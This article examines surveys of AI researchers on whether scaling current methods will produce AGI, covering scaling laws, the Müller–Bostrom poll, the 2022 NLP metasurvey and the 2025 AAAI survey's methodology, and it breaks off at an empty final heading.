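# What AI researchers think about whether scaling current methods will produce general AI

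## The question the surveys ask

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society for AI researchers, published a survey in which 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work. Scaling means improving AI by using more computing power, more data and larger models, without changing the basic method. A great deal of money depends on whether scaling leads to AGI. Fortune (2025), reporting the AAAI result, noted that predictions of near AGI help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware and the energy to run it. Pollsters have asked AI researchers about the prospects for AGI for more than a decade, but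 they have asked different groups different questions. The 76% figure from the AAAI survey is not a forecast that AGI is far off, though someone who sees it without context can easily read it as one.

### What scaling delivers

These systems are neural networks, programs made of many simple units arranged in layers. Every connection between units has a numerical weight (a "parameter"), and training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. Training a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, starts with pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large collection of text to assign a probability to each word that might come next. The model's "loss" measures its error, and is higher the less probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to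 the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts.

In 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how loss responds to scale. They trained models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, on anything from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and found that loss follows a power law. If N is the number of parameters and there is plenty of data, then

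L = (k/N)^0.076

where L is the loss and k is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, about 0.95, whether the model is small or large. Data and computing power obey laws of the same form, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050. Those are small exponents. At 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million times the computing power. Still, the trends ran across more than six orders of magnitude and showed no sign of bending at the top.

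Other results in the paper help explain why scaling became a business strategy. The design of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower ones. Kaplan and colleagues also found that loss fell on kinds of text that had not been in the training data, though it stayed higher than on the training text by a roughly constant amount. So a developer could get a better model by spending more, without a new idea, provided that model and data grew together (eight times the parameters called for about five times the data).

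What they had found, though, was a regularity in one number. Nobody has a settled explanation for it. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) treats the reason for the power law as an open problem, and without a theory it is hard to say where the law should stop holding. (It has to stop somewhere: as Kaplan and colleagues pointed out, the curve must flatten before loss reaches zero.)

The bigger difficulty is working out what a lower loss means for a model's abilities. A model whose loss drops by 5% has become slightly better at predicting the next word of recipes, court judgments and proofs. Nobody can tell from that figure whether it can now run a month-long project or spot the flaw in an unfamiliar kind of argument. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call the relationship between such measures and general intelligence unclear in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and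 Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American policy research organisation RAND.

Some researchers think loss and general intelligence are closely related. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that next-word prediction is a special task because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, as the journalist George Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026). If he is right, a low enough loss might bring general intelligence, but otherwise loss could keep falling for years while models still lack something essential.

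### Reasoning models and symbolic AI

Developers no longer rely on pretraining alone. To make a reasoning model, they train a language model further, using reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good outputs, such as a correct answer to a maths problem, and penalises it for bad ones. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model.

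The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and made up a justification for each line. A reasoning model tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues before settling on the coffee bean.

Trying things out this way uses computing power every time someone asks a question. According to the same report, improvements used to come mostly from larger pretraining runs, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from later stages of training and from computing power at the time of use. What counts as "current approaches" therefore depends on when a survey was taken, since a researcher who answered one in 2022 could not have considered o1.

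Symbolic AI is a much older approach, in which people write explicit rules and logical statements for a machine to apply, instead of having it learn numerical weights. Nicola Jones describes a famous attempt, the Cyc project, in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025). Cyc's builders entered statements such as "people love their children" and "seeing someone you love makes you smile", so the program could conclude that seeing your child would make you smile. Anyone can inspect this reasoning, but everyday knowledge is full of exceptions (not all people love their children), and in the early 2010s neural networks far outperformed symbolic systems.

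Many people who doubt scaling want to combine neural networks with symbolic AI. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, thinks that would probably be a mistake. In a 2019 essay, "The bitter lesson", he argued that since the 1950s researchers have repeatedly tried to build human experts' insights into AI systems, and that this has worked less well than methods that rely on search, learning and a great deal of computing power. Critics reply that he overstates the case. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, for example, combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves.

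### Whether and when

A sufficiency question is about whether scaling current approaches would be enough to reach AGI, while a timing question is about when AGI will arrive, by whatever method. A researcher can expect AGI soon and still doubt that scaling will be enough.

An early forecast for AGI doesn't show that a researcher believes scaling will produce it. Suppose Ana expects AGI by 2035 because she thinks someone will soon find a new way for machines to learn. Tom expects it in 2060, through scaling alone, after decades of building chip factories and power stations. If a survey asked only when AGI will arrive, Ana would seem the enthusiast and Tom the sceptic. But if it asked whether scaling is enough, Ana would side with the 76% who doubt it, and Tom would not.

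Ana is a realistic example. Fortune reported that in early 2025 Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner and then Meta's chief AI scientist, said people would not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). A few months earlier he had written that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though Sarma and colleagues note that he also allowed for much longer.

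A researcher can believe that scaling would produce AGI if someone carried it far enough, and also that nobody will, because the chips, electricity or text will run short. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between whether the present trend will continue and whether it leads to AGI. A survey that asks how likely scaling is to yield AGI combines the two questions, so a respondent who answers "no" could be doubting either one.

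### How high the bar is

If the bar is set low enough, AGI already exists. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, of Stanford University, argued in a 2023 essay that it had arrived, because the language models of the time could already do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. They emphasize the word "general". The first large language models were barely articulate, but people could ask them for almost anything, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman only at arithmetic.

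By contrast, a definition that Sarma and colleagues trace to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt requires AI to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including adapting to new situations and learning new skills. No language model of 2023 came close to this. Even against the more modest standard of a well-educated adult, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, at 27% and its successor GPT-5 at 57%.

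Better models have not ended the argument. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Ben Goertzel, one of the pioneers of AGI research, had been using Astra and told Musser that it only did faster what he could do on his own, and that it lacked a creative spark. Such disagreement complicates the question of whether scaling is sufficient, because two researchers could agree about everything today's models can and cannot do, yet one would say that scaling has already produced AGI and the other that it never will.

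### The two positions

Definitions do not account for all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues describe the sufficiency of scaling as "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting", and they set out a position on each side. (Their report is a synthesis of published arguments. Language models drafted most of its prose, under the direction of the human authors, who checked it. It is a guide to what people argue, and it cannot show how many researchers hold each view.)

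One side holds that scaling is enough, with modest additions such as tools, the ability to look things up, step-by-step reasoning and incremental improvements in design. The scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and its supporters see no reason in principle to expect them to fail at any particular size. If human-written text runs short, developers can train on machine-generated text. Larger models are also good at a wide range of things, including medicine and programming, which suggests that they are learning something general. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, holds this view. He expects models that are good at coding and research to help produce the next generation of models, which will be better at both.

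Researchers on the opposing side think current methods lack something basic, but they disagree about what. Some think a few targeted innovations would be enough, perhaps a better way to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, or LeCun's proposed systems that learn abstract representations of the world by observing it. Others think the problem is deeper, because current systems have no working model of the world and don't understand cause and effect. They also argue that fluent language doesn't prove understanding, a worry for which Emily Bender and colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021. On a stronger version of this view, current systems lack even the creativity to invent the methods that would replace them. New evidence could most easily weaken this version, because any original research that AI systems do by themselves counts against it.

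Both sides expect larger models to keep getting better scores, so better scores will not settle much. Sarma and colleagues would instead look at whether the gains from single training runs costing $10 billion or more carry over to new kinds of problem, reasoning about causes, and long jobs with many steps. They concede that nobody yet has a dependable way to tell real generalisation from a clever blend of things the model has seen before.

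The line between the camps is also less clear than their slogans suggest. Step-by-step reasoning counts as one of the modest additions, yet models needed a new kind of training to become good at it. A researcher who thinks AGI needs one more advance of about that size could honestly answer yes or no when asked whether current methods are enough.

### Reading a survey

A survey's population is the group whose opinions the pollster wants to describe. The term "AI researchers" is too vague to define one. It could mean the members of a professional society, everyone with a paper at certain conferences, or the staff of the companies that build the largest models, and there is no reason to expect these groups to agree.

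The response rate is the share of invited people who answer a survey. It matters because the results can be skewed if people who answer hold different views from those who don't, an error called non-response bias. Suppose a pollster writes to 1,000 researchers, of whom 500 believe in scaling and 500 doubt it. If a fifth of the doubters reply but only a tenth of the believers, the pollster gets 100 answers from doubters and 50 from believers, and reports that two-thirds of the field has doubts. Writing to ten times as many people would not correct the error if each group replied at the same rate as before. A low response rate does not prove that the results are biased (if a tenth of each group had replied, they would have shown the even split), but it leaves more room for bias. The bias can also run the other way, and Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers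 who are optimistic about their field's potential.

Finally, a framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a pollster asks a question, even though the subject is the same. For example, a pollster can ask for the probability of AGI by 2040, or for the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. People are not perfectly consistent, so their answers to the two questions may not fit together.

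Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the AAAI result as a judgment on scaling up large language models. The survey's phrase was "current AI approaches", which include much more than language models. A respondent could think language models are a dead end and still have hope for another current approach.

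## Two earlier polls: Müller and Bostrom in 2012–2013, and language researchers in 2022

Two teams asked researchers related questions before the AAAI did, but worded them differently. In 2012 and 2013, two philosophers at Oxford asked experts which lines of research might contribute most to human-level AI. In 2022, language researchers asked their colleagues whether scaling would be enough to solve their field's problems.

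### The Oxford questionnaire

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a short online questionnaire that they sent to four groups in turn.

| Group | When asked | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | November 2012 | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| People at two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012 | About ten days after the conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% |
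| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | April 2013 | About 250 | 26 | 10% |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | May 2013 | 100 | 29 | 29% |

In all they got 170 answers from 549 invitations, or 31%. (Someone who belonged to two groups filled in the form once and counted in both.)

The four groups together are not much like the field as a whole. People from the AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 answers, and Müller and Bostrom describe them as committed to the view that AI research should return to general intelligence. The philosophy conference attracted theorists, many of them critical of claims that progress would be easy. Only 55 answers came from the two groups closest to ordinary technical research. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so the two conference groups knew who was asking, which probably helps explain why they replied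 more often.

Some people refused on principle. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher famous for his criticism of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". To check whether sceptics like him were missing from the results, the pair picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by email to take part. Three did, which is too few to tell.

Müller and Bostrom avoided the term "artificial general intelligence" because they thought people would associate it with a particular camp. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as AI that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave such AI a 10% chance of existing by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Among the most-cited authors, the median year for a 50% chance was 2050. Later surveys used the same term for a harder milestone.

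The poll became well known for those dates. The question relevant to scaling came just before the one about dates. Müller and Bostrom included it partly to make people think about what such a machine would require before they guessed when it would arrive.

### Which approaches would matter

Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to high-level machine intelligence. Respondents could choose as many as they liked from a list of 17.

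| Option | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that join memory, perception, reasoning and so on in one system) | 42.0% |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience (the study of how brains process information) | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems (AI that has a body and learns by using it) | 34.9% |
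| Other methods, currently completely unknown | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation (copying the workings of a brain in software) | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29.0% |
| Other methods that somebody already knows about | 23.7% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory (the study of the shortest programs that produce a given output) | 20.7% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |
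| Swarm intelligence (many simple units acting together) | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian nets (networks of linked probabilities) | 2.6% |

No option was chosen by a majority of respondents, even though the average respondent ticked between four and five. The top three all involve learning from the human mind or brain. Logic-based systems, the option closest to the older tradition of symbolic AI, got about half as many ticks as neural networks, so respondents were not simply favoring that tradition.

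Müller and Bostrom report a significant difference between the groups on only one option, whole brain emulation. It was ticked by 46% of people from the AGI conferences and none of the most-cited authors. The groups were so small that the lack of other significant differences is weak evidence of agreement. If 40% of 29 people tick a box, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, so the most-cited authors could have been much keener on neural networks than the theorists without the poll detecting it.

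About 30 people ticked an option near the bottom of the list, "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only two said that high-level machine intelligence would never have even a 10% chance of existing. Perhaps some of the 30 skipped the question about dates, misread the option, or meant that no single method would be enough. This mismatch is a reason not to read much into small differences between the shares.

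### What happened next

As the first invitations went out, deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) was just taking off. Geoffrey Hinton and two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, had built AlexNet, a neural network that recognises objects in photographs. It won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and Krizhevsky presented it at a computer vision conference that autumn. He had trained it on two graphics chips, according to eWeek's *Revolutionary Code in AI History is Now Open Source*.

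The underlying idea was much older. By then, according to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, researchers could train on ImageNet, a collection of images completed in 2009 that was several orders of magnitude larger than any earlier one, and graphics chips had made large amounts of computation affordable. In the first two years of the contest, before AlexNet, the best systems had improved only slightly.

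Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets ranked fourth, fifth and sixth in the poll. They drove most of the progress of the following decade, and language models use all three.

This result reflects less badly on the experts than it seems to. About 81 people chose cognitive science, which came first, and about 60 chose large datasets, which came sixth, a difference of only about 21 people. The options also overlapped. Someone who chose "algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience" may well have been thinking of neural networks, which were originally inspired by the brain. And Müller and Bostrom asked what might contribute most to machines that can do most human jobs, not what would work best over the next ten years. A respondent who chose cognitive science could still maintain that neural networks will need its help to reach that level.

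Still, respondents could tick more than one box, so anyone who thought neural networks had a good chance of being important had no reason to leave that one empty. About 60% did leave it empty, in the same months that AlexNet was changing computer vision. Nearly two-thirds did not tick large datasets, so at most 35.5% can have ticked all three of the ingredients that mattered. Müller and Bostrom do not report how many did. So the experts had not overlooked this combination, but they gave little sign of recognising how important it would be.

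It is hard to say how much this should count against later doubts about scaling. The evidence is a single question, which the poll's designers used as a primer, and they wrote that "the particular options are not of much significance". People who were bad at spotting which method would advance fastest might also be better at judging whether that method will be enough. Still, the poll is a reason to be careful with confident claims from the field about which ingredients AGI needs, whether they favour scaling or oppose it.

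Müller and Bostrom also checked whether the approaches respondents favoured were related to when they expected high-level machine intelligence. They had thought, for example, that people who considered a body essential might give later dates. They found no relationship between favoured approaches and dates.

### Language researchers in 2022

Ten years later, neural networks had become the dominant approach to AI, and researchers were arguing about how far they could go. The argument was especially lively in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) surveyed NLP researchers in May and June 2022 and reported the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* The leading systems at the time included OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. ChatGPT came out that November, and the first widely known reasoning model came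 more than two years after the survey.

The target population was the 6,323 people who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at the main NLP venues, those of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Michael and colleagues advertised the survey on Twitter and in an email to ACL members, handed out flyers and stickers at a conference in Dublin, and wrote personally to 568 of the most prolific authors. They promised to give $10 to charity for each response. The respondents were therefore not a random sample. The survey was completed by 480 people, including 327 from the target population, or about 5% of it. All the published results are for those 327.

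This recruitment method produced a self-selected sample. About 73% of respondents worked in academia and 22% in industry. Americans made up 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of ACL members, and only 8% came from Asia and the Pacific, compared with 26% of members. More than a third had heard of the survey through Twitter. Michael and colleagues decided not to adjust the figures for these imbalances because they had no reliable data on the target population's make-up, and the few Asian researchers who answered might not be typical of those who didn't.

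The survey consisted mostly of strongly worded statements. Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, with no neutral option, and Michael and colleagues told them to pick a side even if they only leaned slightly. (People could also say that a statement was ill-posed or that they did not know enough. The percentages leave those answers out.)

For the statement on scaling, respondents had to imagine all the computing power and training data that might become available by the end of the century. The claim was that larger versions of "established existing techniques" would then be enough to solve, for practical purposes, any NLP problem that matters in the real world. Only 17% of respondents agreed, including those who agreed weakly.

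The word "any" makes this statement easy to reject. A researcher who thought scaling would solve everything except, say, translation from languages with hardly any written texts should have disagreed. But the statement also assumes a century's worth of chips and data, so a shortage of money or electricity in the next few years would not be a reason to disagree. Disagreement is therefore closer to a judgment of the methods themselves.

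The claim is about language and doesn't mention AGI, but the two are connected. AI that matched people at all cognitive work could do any language task that people can. So someone who thinks scaling could never solve some important language problem that people manage easily should also doubt that scaling could produce AGI in that demanding sense.

### Guessing what colleagues think

Michael and colleagues called their project a "metasurvey" because they also asked respondents to predict the results. After each group of statements, respondents estimated what share of the target population would agree with each one, choosing from five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). To calculate averages, Michael and colleagues used the middle of each band, so a guess of 40–60% counted as 50%.

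Respondents guessed, on average, that 47% of the field would agree with the scaling statement, but opponents outnumbered supporters by nearly five to one. In the first version of the paper, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) note that this was the largest gap between predicted and actual opinion for any statement.

Part of this gap could come from the method. People who have no idea what their colleagues think tend to guess near the middle, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge. A true figure of 17% also leaves far more room to guess too high than too low. Across the 32 agree-or-disagree statements, the average guesses did fall in a narrower range, from 35% to 73%, while actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89%.

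Other answers show that guessing near the middle cannot be the whole explanation, though. Exactly 50% of respondents agreed that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as a diagram that marks the subject, verb and object of a sentence, would be necessary for some important problems in NLP. A guess near the middle would have been right, but the average guess was 38%. Similarly, 51% agreed that strong assumptions built into a system by experts, such as symbolic rules, would be necessary for some important problems, while the average guess was 37%. In both cases, respondents again overestimated their colleagues' attachment to scaling. They also expected 58% to agree that the field focused too much on scaling up models, and 72% did.

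Michael and colleagues suggest that researchers may have misjudged their own field because social media can amplify a few prominent or controversial voices, and large models were much discussed in 2022. They also suggest that respondents may have pictured a population with more industry researchers than the survey reached. If industry researchers are more optimistic about scaling, some of the guesses could have been closer to the field's actual views than the survey's 17%. This can't be checked because nobody asked respondents what mix of people they had in mind.

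Because of this misjudgement, a young researcher may avoid a topic that most reviewers would value. Authors may spend pages defending a view that nearly everyone shares, or take for granted one that few accept. The misjudgement should also make outsiders wary of asking a handful of researchers what "the field" thinks about scaling. In 2022, researchers who answered that question honestly would have been badly wrong on average, even if they had described their own opinions accurately.

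People's predictions of how others will answer can also help identify the right answer to a factual question when most people get it wrong, according to a method that Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed in 2017. The method chooses the answer that proves more popular than people predicted. Suppose a pollster asks whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. Most people say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. The few who know that the capital is Canberra say no, but they also know that the mistake is common, so they too expect many people to say yes. The correct answer, "no", is therefore more popular than predicted.

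Applied to the 2022 survey, this rule would pick the doubters' answer, since 83% rejected the scaling statement and the average respondent expected only 53% to reject it. But the rule works because a minority already knows the answer, and nobody in 2022 knew what scaling would achieve by 2100. Michael and colleagues describe the rule's record on predictions about the future as mixed and do not treat the surprisingly popular answers as true.

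### Doubting scaling while expecting progress

It would be easy to take the 17% as a sign that language researchers were unimpressed by large models. They were not. Asked whether recent developments in large-scale machine learning were "significant steps toward the development of AGI", 57% agreed, and this time the average guess was also 57%. A similar share, 58%, thought that understanding AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. (Michael and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined and told people to use whatever definition they thought best.)

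Some simple arithmetic shows how often the two opinions must have gone together. Suppose that everyone who accepted the scaling statement also thought that large models were a step toward AGI. That accounts for at most 17 of the 57 percentage points. The other 40 must have come from people who thought that large models were significant progress and that scaling existing techniques would not be enough. (The figure is approximate, because the two percentages leave out slightly different people.)

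A researcher could consistently regard GPT-3 as a significant step toward AGI and doubt that a larger version would be enough. They might think that AGI would contain something like GPT-3 along with other parts that nobody had yet built.

Opinions about large models were loosely correlated. People who thought that a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense" were more likely to see progress toward AGI (a correlation of 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect match) and to accept the scaling statement (0.30). Across the whole survey, answers varied most along a dimension running from enthusiasm for large-scale modelling to scepticism about it, but this dimension accounted for less than 12% of the variation. Michael and colleagues concluded that dividing the field into camps for and against scaling would hide a great deal of disagreement within each.

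The doubters did not agree on an alternative either. Since 83% of respondents rejected the scaling statement and 50% thought explicit linguistic structure necessary, at least roughly a third must have doubted scaling without thinking such structure necessary. When Michael and colleagues asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, the most popular answer, at 33%, was better ways of formulating problems and designing tasks. Respondents had expected "hardware and data scaling" to be the most popular.

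Some of these opinions can be checked fairly soon. In 2022, 61% of respondents thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would take clear inspiration from specific results in the past 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. That surprised Michael and colleagues, who saw little such inspiration in the most-cited systems at the time.

The scaling statement will be harder to judge because it is about "established existing techniques", and the techniques soon changed. By the time the final version of the paper appeared in July 2023, OpenAI had released GPT-4, and some researchers were calling it a step toward AGI. Michael and colleagues observed that more training data had brought further gains. They added that the best models also used new methods, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticise and revise its own answers according to a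 written list of principles. As with step-by-step reasoning, both supporters and doubters of scaling could cite such methods as support for their view.

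## The 2025 AAAI survey

The AAAI asked its community about AGI directly, whereas the 2022 survey of language researchers covered problems in language. The 76% figure comes from a questionnaire that accompanied a much longer document, in which a panel of senior researchers gave their own views of the field. Journalists often conflated the questionnaire with the document.

### The panel and the questionnaire

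Francesca Rossi of IBM, then the AAAI's president, picked 24 experienced AI researchers for the panel. They worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly through monthly online calls, and met in person for a day in January 2025. Rossi announced their report at the AAAI's 2025 conference (Smith, 2025, *Report on the future of AI research*). It has 17 chapters, each on one topic, such as reasoning, hardware, AGI or geopolitics.

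Of the 25 panel members, including Rossi, 20 gave only a university as their affiliation. The others worked wholly or partly for IBM, Microsoft, Sony or the research institute SRI International. Nobody on the panel gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta as an employer, although AAAI lists Peter Norvig, under Google, as an outside contributor to the AGI chapter. The other two outside contributors were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research.

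Rossi also wanted the opinion of "the entire AAAI community", so the society's staff prepared and sent out a survey on the same topics. It drew 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. Most (67%) were affiliated mainly with academia, and 19% worked in corporate research. Just over half (53%) were from North America, 20% from Asia and 19% from Europe. The chapters summarise the answers under the heading "Community Opinion", and the panel wrote the rest.

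The panel's views were more mixed than the 76% figure might suggest. In its chapter on embodied AI, such as robots, the panel found "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building such systems with human-level abilities, and suggested that researchers might already have some or even most of the building blocks. The reasoning chapter lists as an open question whether AGI-level reasoning will need breakthroughs beyond both language models and symbolic AI. But according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel also found serious gaps in current systems, which plan poorly over long periods, cannot keep learning after training, lack a structured memory of past events, and are weak at reasoning about causes.

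### What respondents said about AGI

In the AGI chapter, the panel took the 76% who doubted that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI as a sign of doubts about whether "current machine learning paradigms" are enough. The second phrase is slightly narrower, because machine learning is only part of AI. The report also describes plenty of current work on logical solvers and on systems that combine them with neural networks. A respondent who took "current AI approaches" literally would have been judging that work too.

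The other published results on AGI concern what people should do about it, and none of them gives a date. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites one of these results, that 77% of respondents gave priority to designing AI systems "with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and 23% to the direct pursuit of AGI. The forum writer van der Weij relays the AAAI report's interpretation that AGI lacks consensus support as the field's main goal. The result supports that interpretation, but it doesn't show that 77% opposed building AGI, because someone who wants safe AGI could easily have chosen the risk-benefit option.

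The Decoder reports that 70% of respondents also opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, while 82% thought that any AGI systems built by private companies should be under public control. If the same people answered both questions, at least 52% held both views. Some may have opposed a pause for practical reasons, since RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that most either did not support a halt or believed that nobody could enforce one.

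A researcher may think that AGI needs another breakthrough beyond scaling and still want it under public control, because they worry about what happens after someone finds that breakthrough.

### How much symbolic AI

In a related question from the reasoning chapter, respondents estimated the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques that a system would need to reach human-level reasoning, and 61.8% put it at half or more (37% said about half and 24.8% said three-quarters or more). The remaining 38.2% said a quarter or less.

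Taken at face value, the answers imply that the approach behind nearly all the progress of the previous decade would make up at most half of a system that reasons as well as a person. This goes well beyond doubting that larger models will be enough.

It is hard to know what respondents meant by a percentage, though. The symbolic share of Stockfish, the hybrid chess program, could be very different if measured by lines of code rather than computing time. A language model that writes a short program, runs it and reads the result is at least as hard to classify. Respondents who agreed on how such a system should work might still have given different percentages.

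Other answers in the chapter suggest that many respondents had a loose idea of "symbolic" in mind. When asked which properties a process needs to count as reasoning, 77.5% chose the ability to incorporate knowledge and 72.5% the ability to provide explanations. Only 37.4% required a guarantee of correct conclusions, and 23.7% the use of a formal system and a solver (a program that works out the consequences of precise rules). Formal systems and solvers are central to traditional symbolic AI. Since 61.8% wanted a system at least half symbolic, many of them must have thought that reasoning doesn't require a formal system. They may have believed that reasoning can be informal but that reaching the human level also takes formal methods. Or they may have been thinking of something more like organised knowledge and checkable steps.

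The chapter expresses surprise at how few people required guaranteed correctness. It suggests that the field might need to do more to communicate the successes of formal reasoning, such as checking computer chips for design errors.

Slightly over 55% of the survey's respondents chose to answer the questions on reasoning, and 79% of those said the topic was relevant to their own research. The 61.8% therefore represents about 160 people, roughly a third of everyone who took the survey. Researchers who study reasoning may well know best what it requires, but they are also more likely than other AI researchers to have spent their careers on the methods the question was about.

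### How many people answered

Respondents to the AAAI survey chose which topics to answer questions on, so each result is based on at most 475 people. Three chapters give the share of respondents who answered and, among those, the share who considered the topic at least somewhat relevant to their own research.

| Topic | Share of the 475 who answered | Share of those who called it relevant to their research |
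|---|---|---|
| AI reasoning | Slightly over 55% | 79% |
| AI perception vs. reality (hype) | 36% | 72% |
| Embodied AI | 31% | 74% |

Probably 160 people answered the questions for a fourth chapter, on ethics and safety, which would be about 34% of the survey's respondents. Ten of the twelve percentages in that chapter's summary, including 58.75%, 49.38% and 71.88%, match whole numbers of people out of 160 (94, 79 and 115 in these cases).

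The column on relevance shows why self-selection matters. Three-quarters of those who chose the embodied AI questions did work to which robots are relevant, but the share among all AI researchers is probably lower. Two chapters warn readers about this. *AI Perception vs. Reality* (2025), which Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) chaired, says in its summary that respondents were self-selected and that readers must keep "that bias" in mind.

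It is not clear how many people answered the AGI questions. If the response rate was between the 31% for embodied AI and the 55% for reasoning, about 147 to 261 people answered, and the 76% represents about 110 to 200 of them. The rate may have been higher, since nearly everyone in the field has an opinion on AGI.

The direction of any self-selection bias is also uncertain, because people who work toward AGI and people who were tired of hearing about it both had a reason to choose the topic. The direction is easier to guess for the reasoning topic.

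### What else is missing

The AAAI did not say how many people it invited, so nobody can calculate a response rate for the survey as a whole. The 475 respondents could be a large share of those invited or a tiny one. The AAAI also did not say when the survey was open. Surveys of this kind routinely report both the number of people invited and the dates. For example, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and ran their survey from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They report that 7,595 people started it, which they count as a response rate of 7.6%, and that 5,318 finished. That rate is low, but knowing it helps readers judge how much room there is for non-response bias.

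The missing dates matter because two reasoning models came out while the panel was at work. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on its own model, R1, in January 2025. The panel's chapter on reasoning cites that paper, so its writers had time to take R1 into account. But respondents may have answered before R1 appeared, or even before o1. If so, "current AI approaches" would have meant something different to them than to people who read the result in March.

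A definition of AGI is also missing. The Decoder notes that the field has no formal definition and no agreed test. Norvig, who contributed to the AGI chapter, held that AGI had arrived by 2023, and on that view it makes little sense to ask whether scaling is likely to produce it. Rossi acknowledged the difficulty in an interview with Brodsky for *Beyond big models*, an article in an IBM magazine: "Different people mean different things when they talk about AGI."

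The AAAI also combined "unlikely" and "very unlikely" into a single figure, although the two answers can mean very different probabilities. For example, respondents might mean a 25% chance by "unlikely" and a 5% chance by "very unlikely". The doubters would then give scaling an average chance of about 23% if 70 of the 76 percentage points were "unlikely", but about 7% if 70 were "very unlikely". That difference matters to a government deciding whether to prepare for AGI within a few years, because a chance of nearly one in four is reason enough to prepare. The AAAI did not publish results by employer either, so readers cannot tell whether the 19% from corporate research answered differently from the academics.

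These gaps are partly due to the survey's purpose. Rossi wanted the community's reactions to 17 topics to accompany the panel's essays, and wrote the report for readers both inside and outside the field. O'Donovan and colleagues, who have a low opinion of surveys that ask researchers to forecast events, speak more favorably of the AAAI for asking scientists to reflect on their own field. That description fits most of the questionnaire, but whether scaling will produce AGI is a prediction, and readers need the same information about it as about any other prediction.

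Some of the questions were also leading. In the chapter on hype, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality. The next question, as the chapter gives it, was "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?" This wording assumed that there was a mismatch and that it was doing harm, and 90% chose some kind of harm. The chapter also contains an arithmetic error. It reports that 59% supported a public record of predictions about AI, but the 40% who agreed and the 29% who strongly agreed add up to 69%. None of this shows that the 76% is wrong, but it suggests that the AAAI wanted a rough sense of opinion and did not prepare the figures for close study.

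### How journalists reported it

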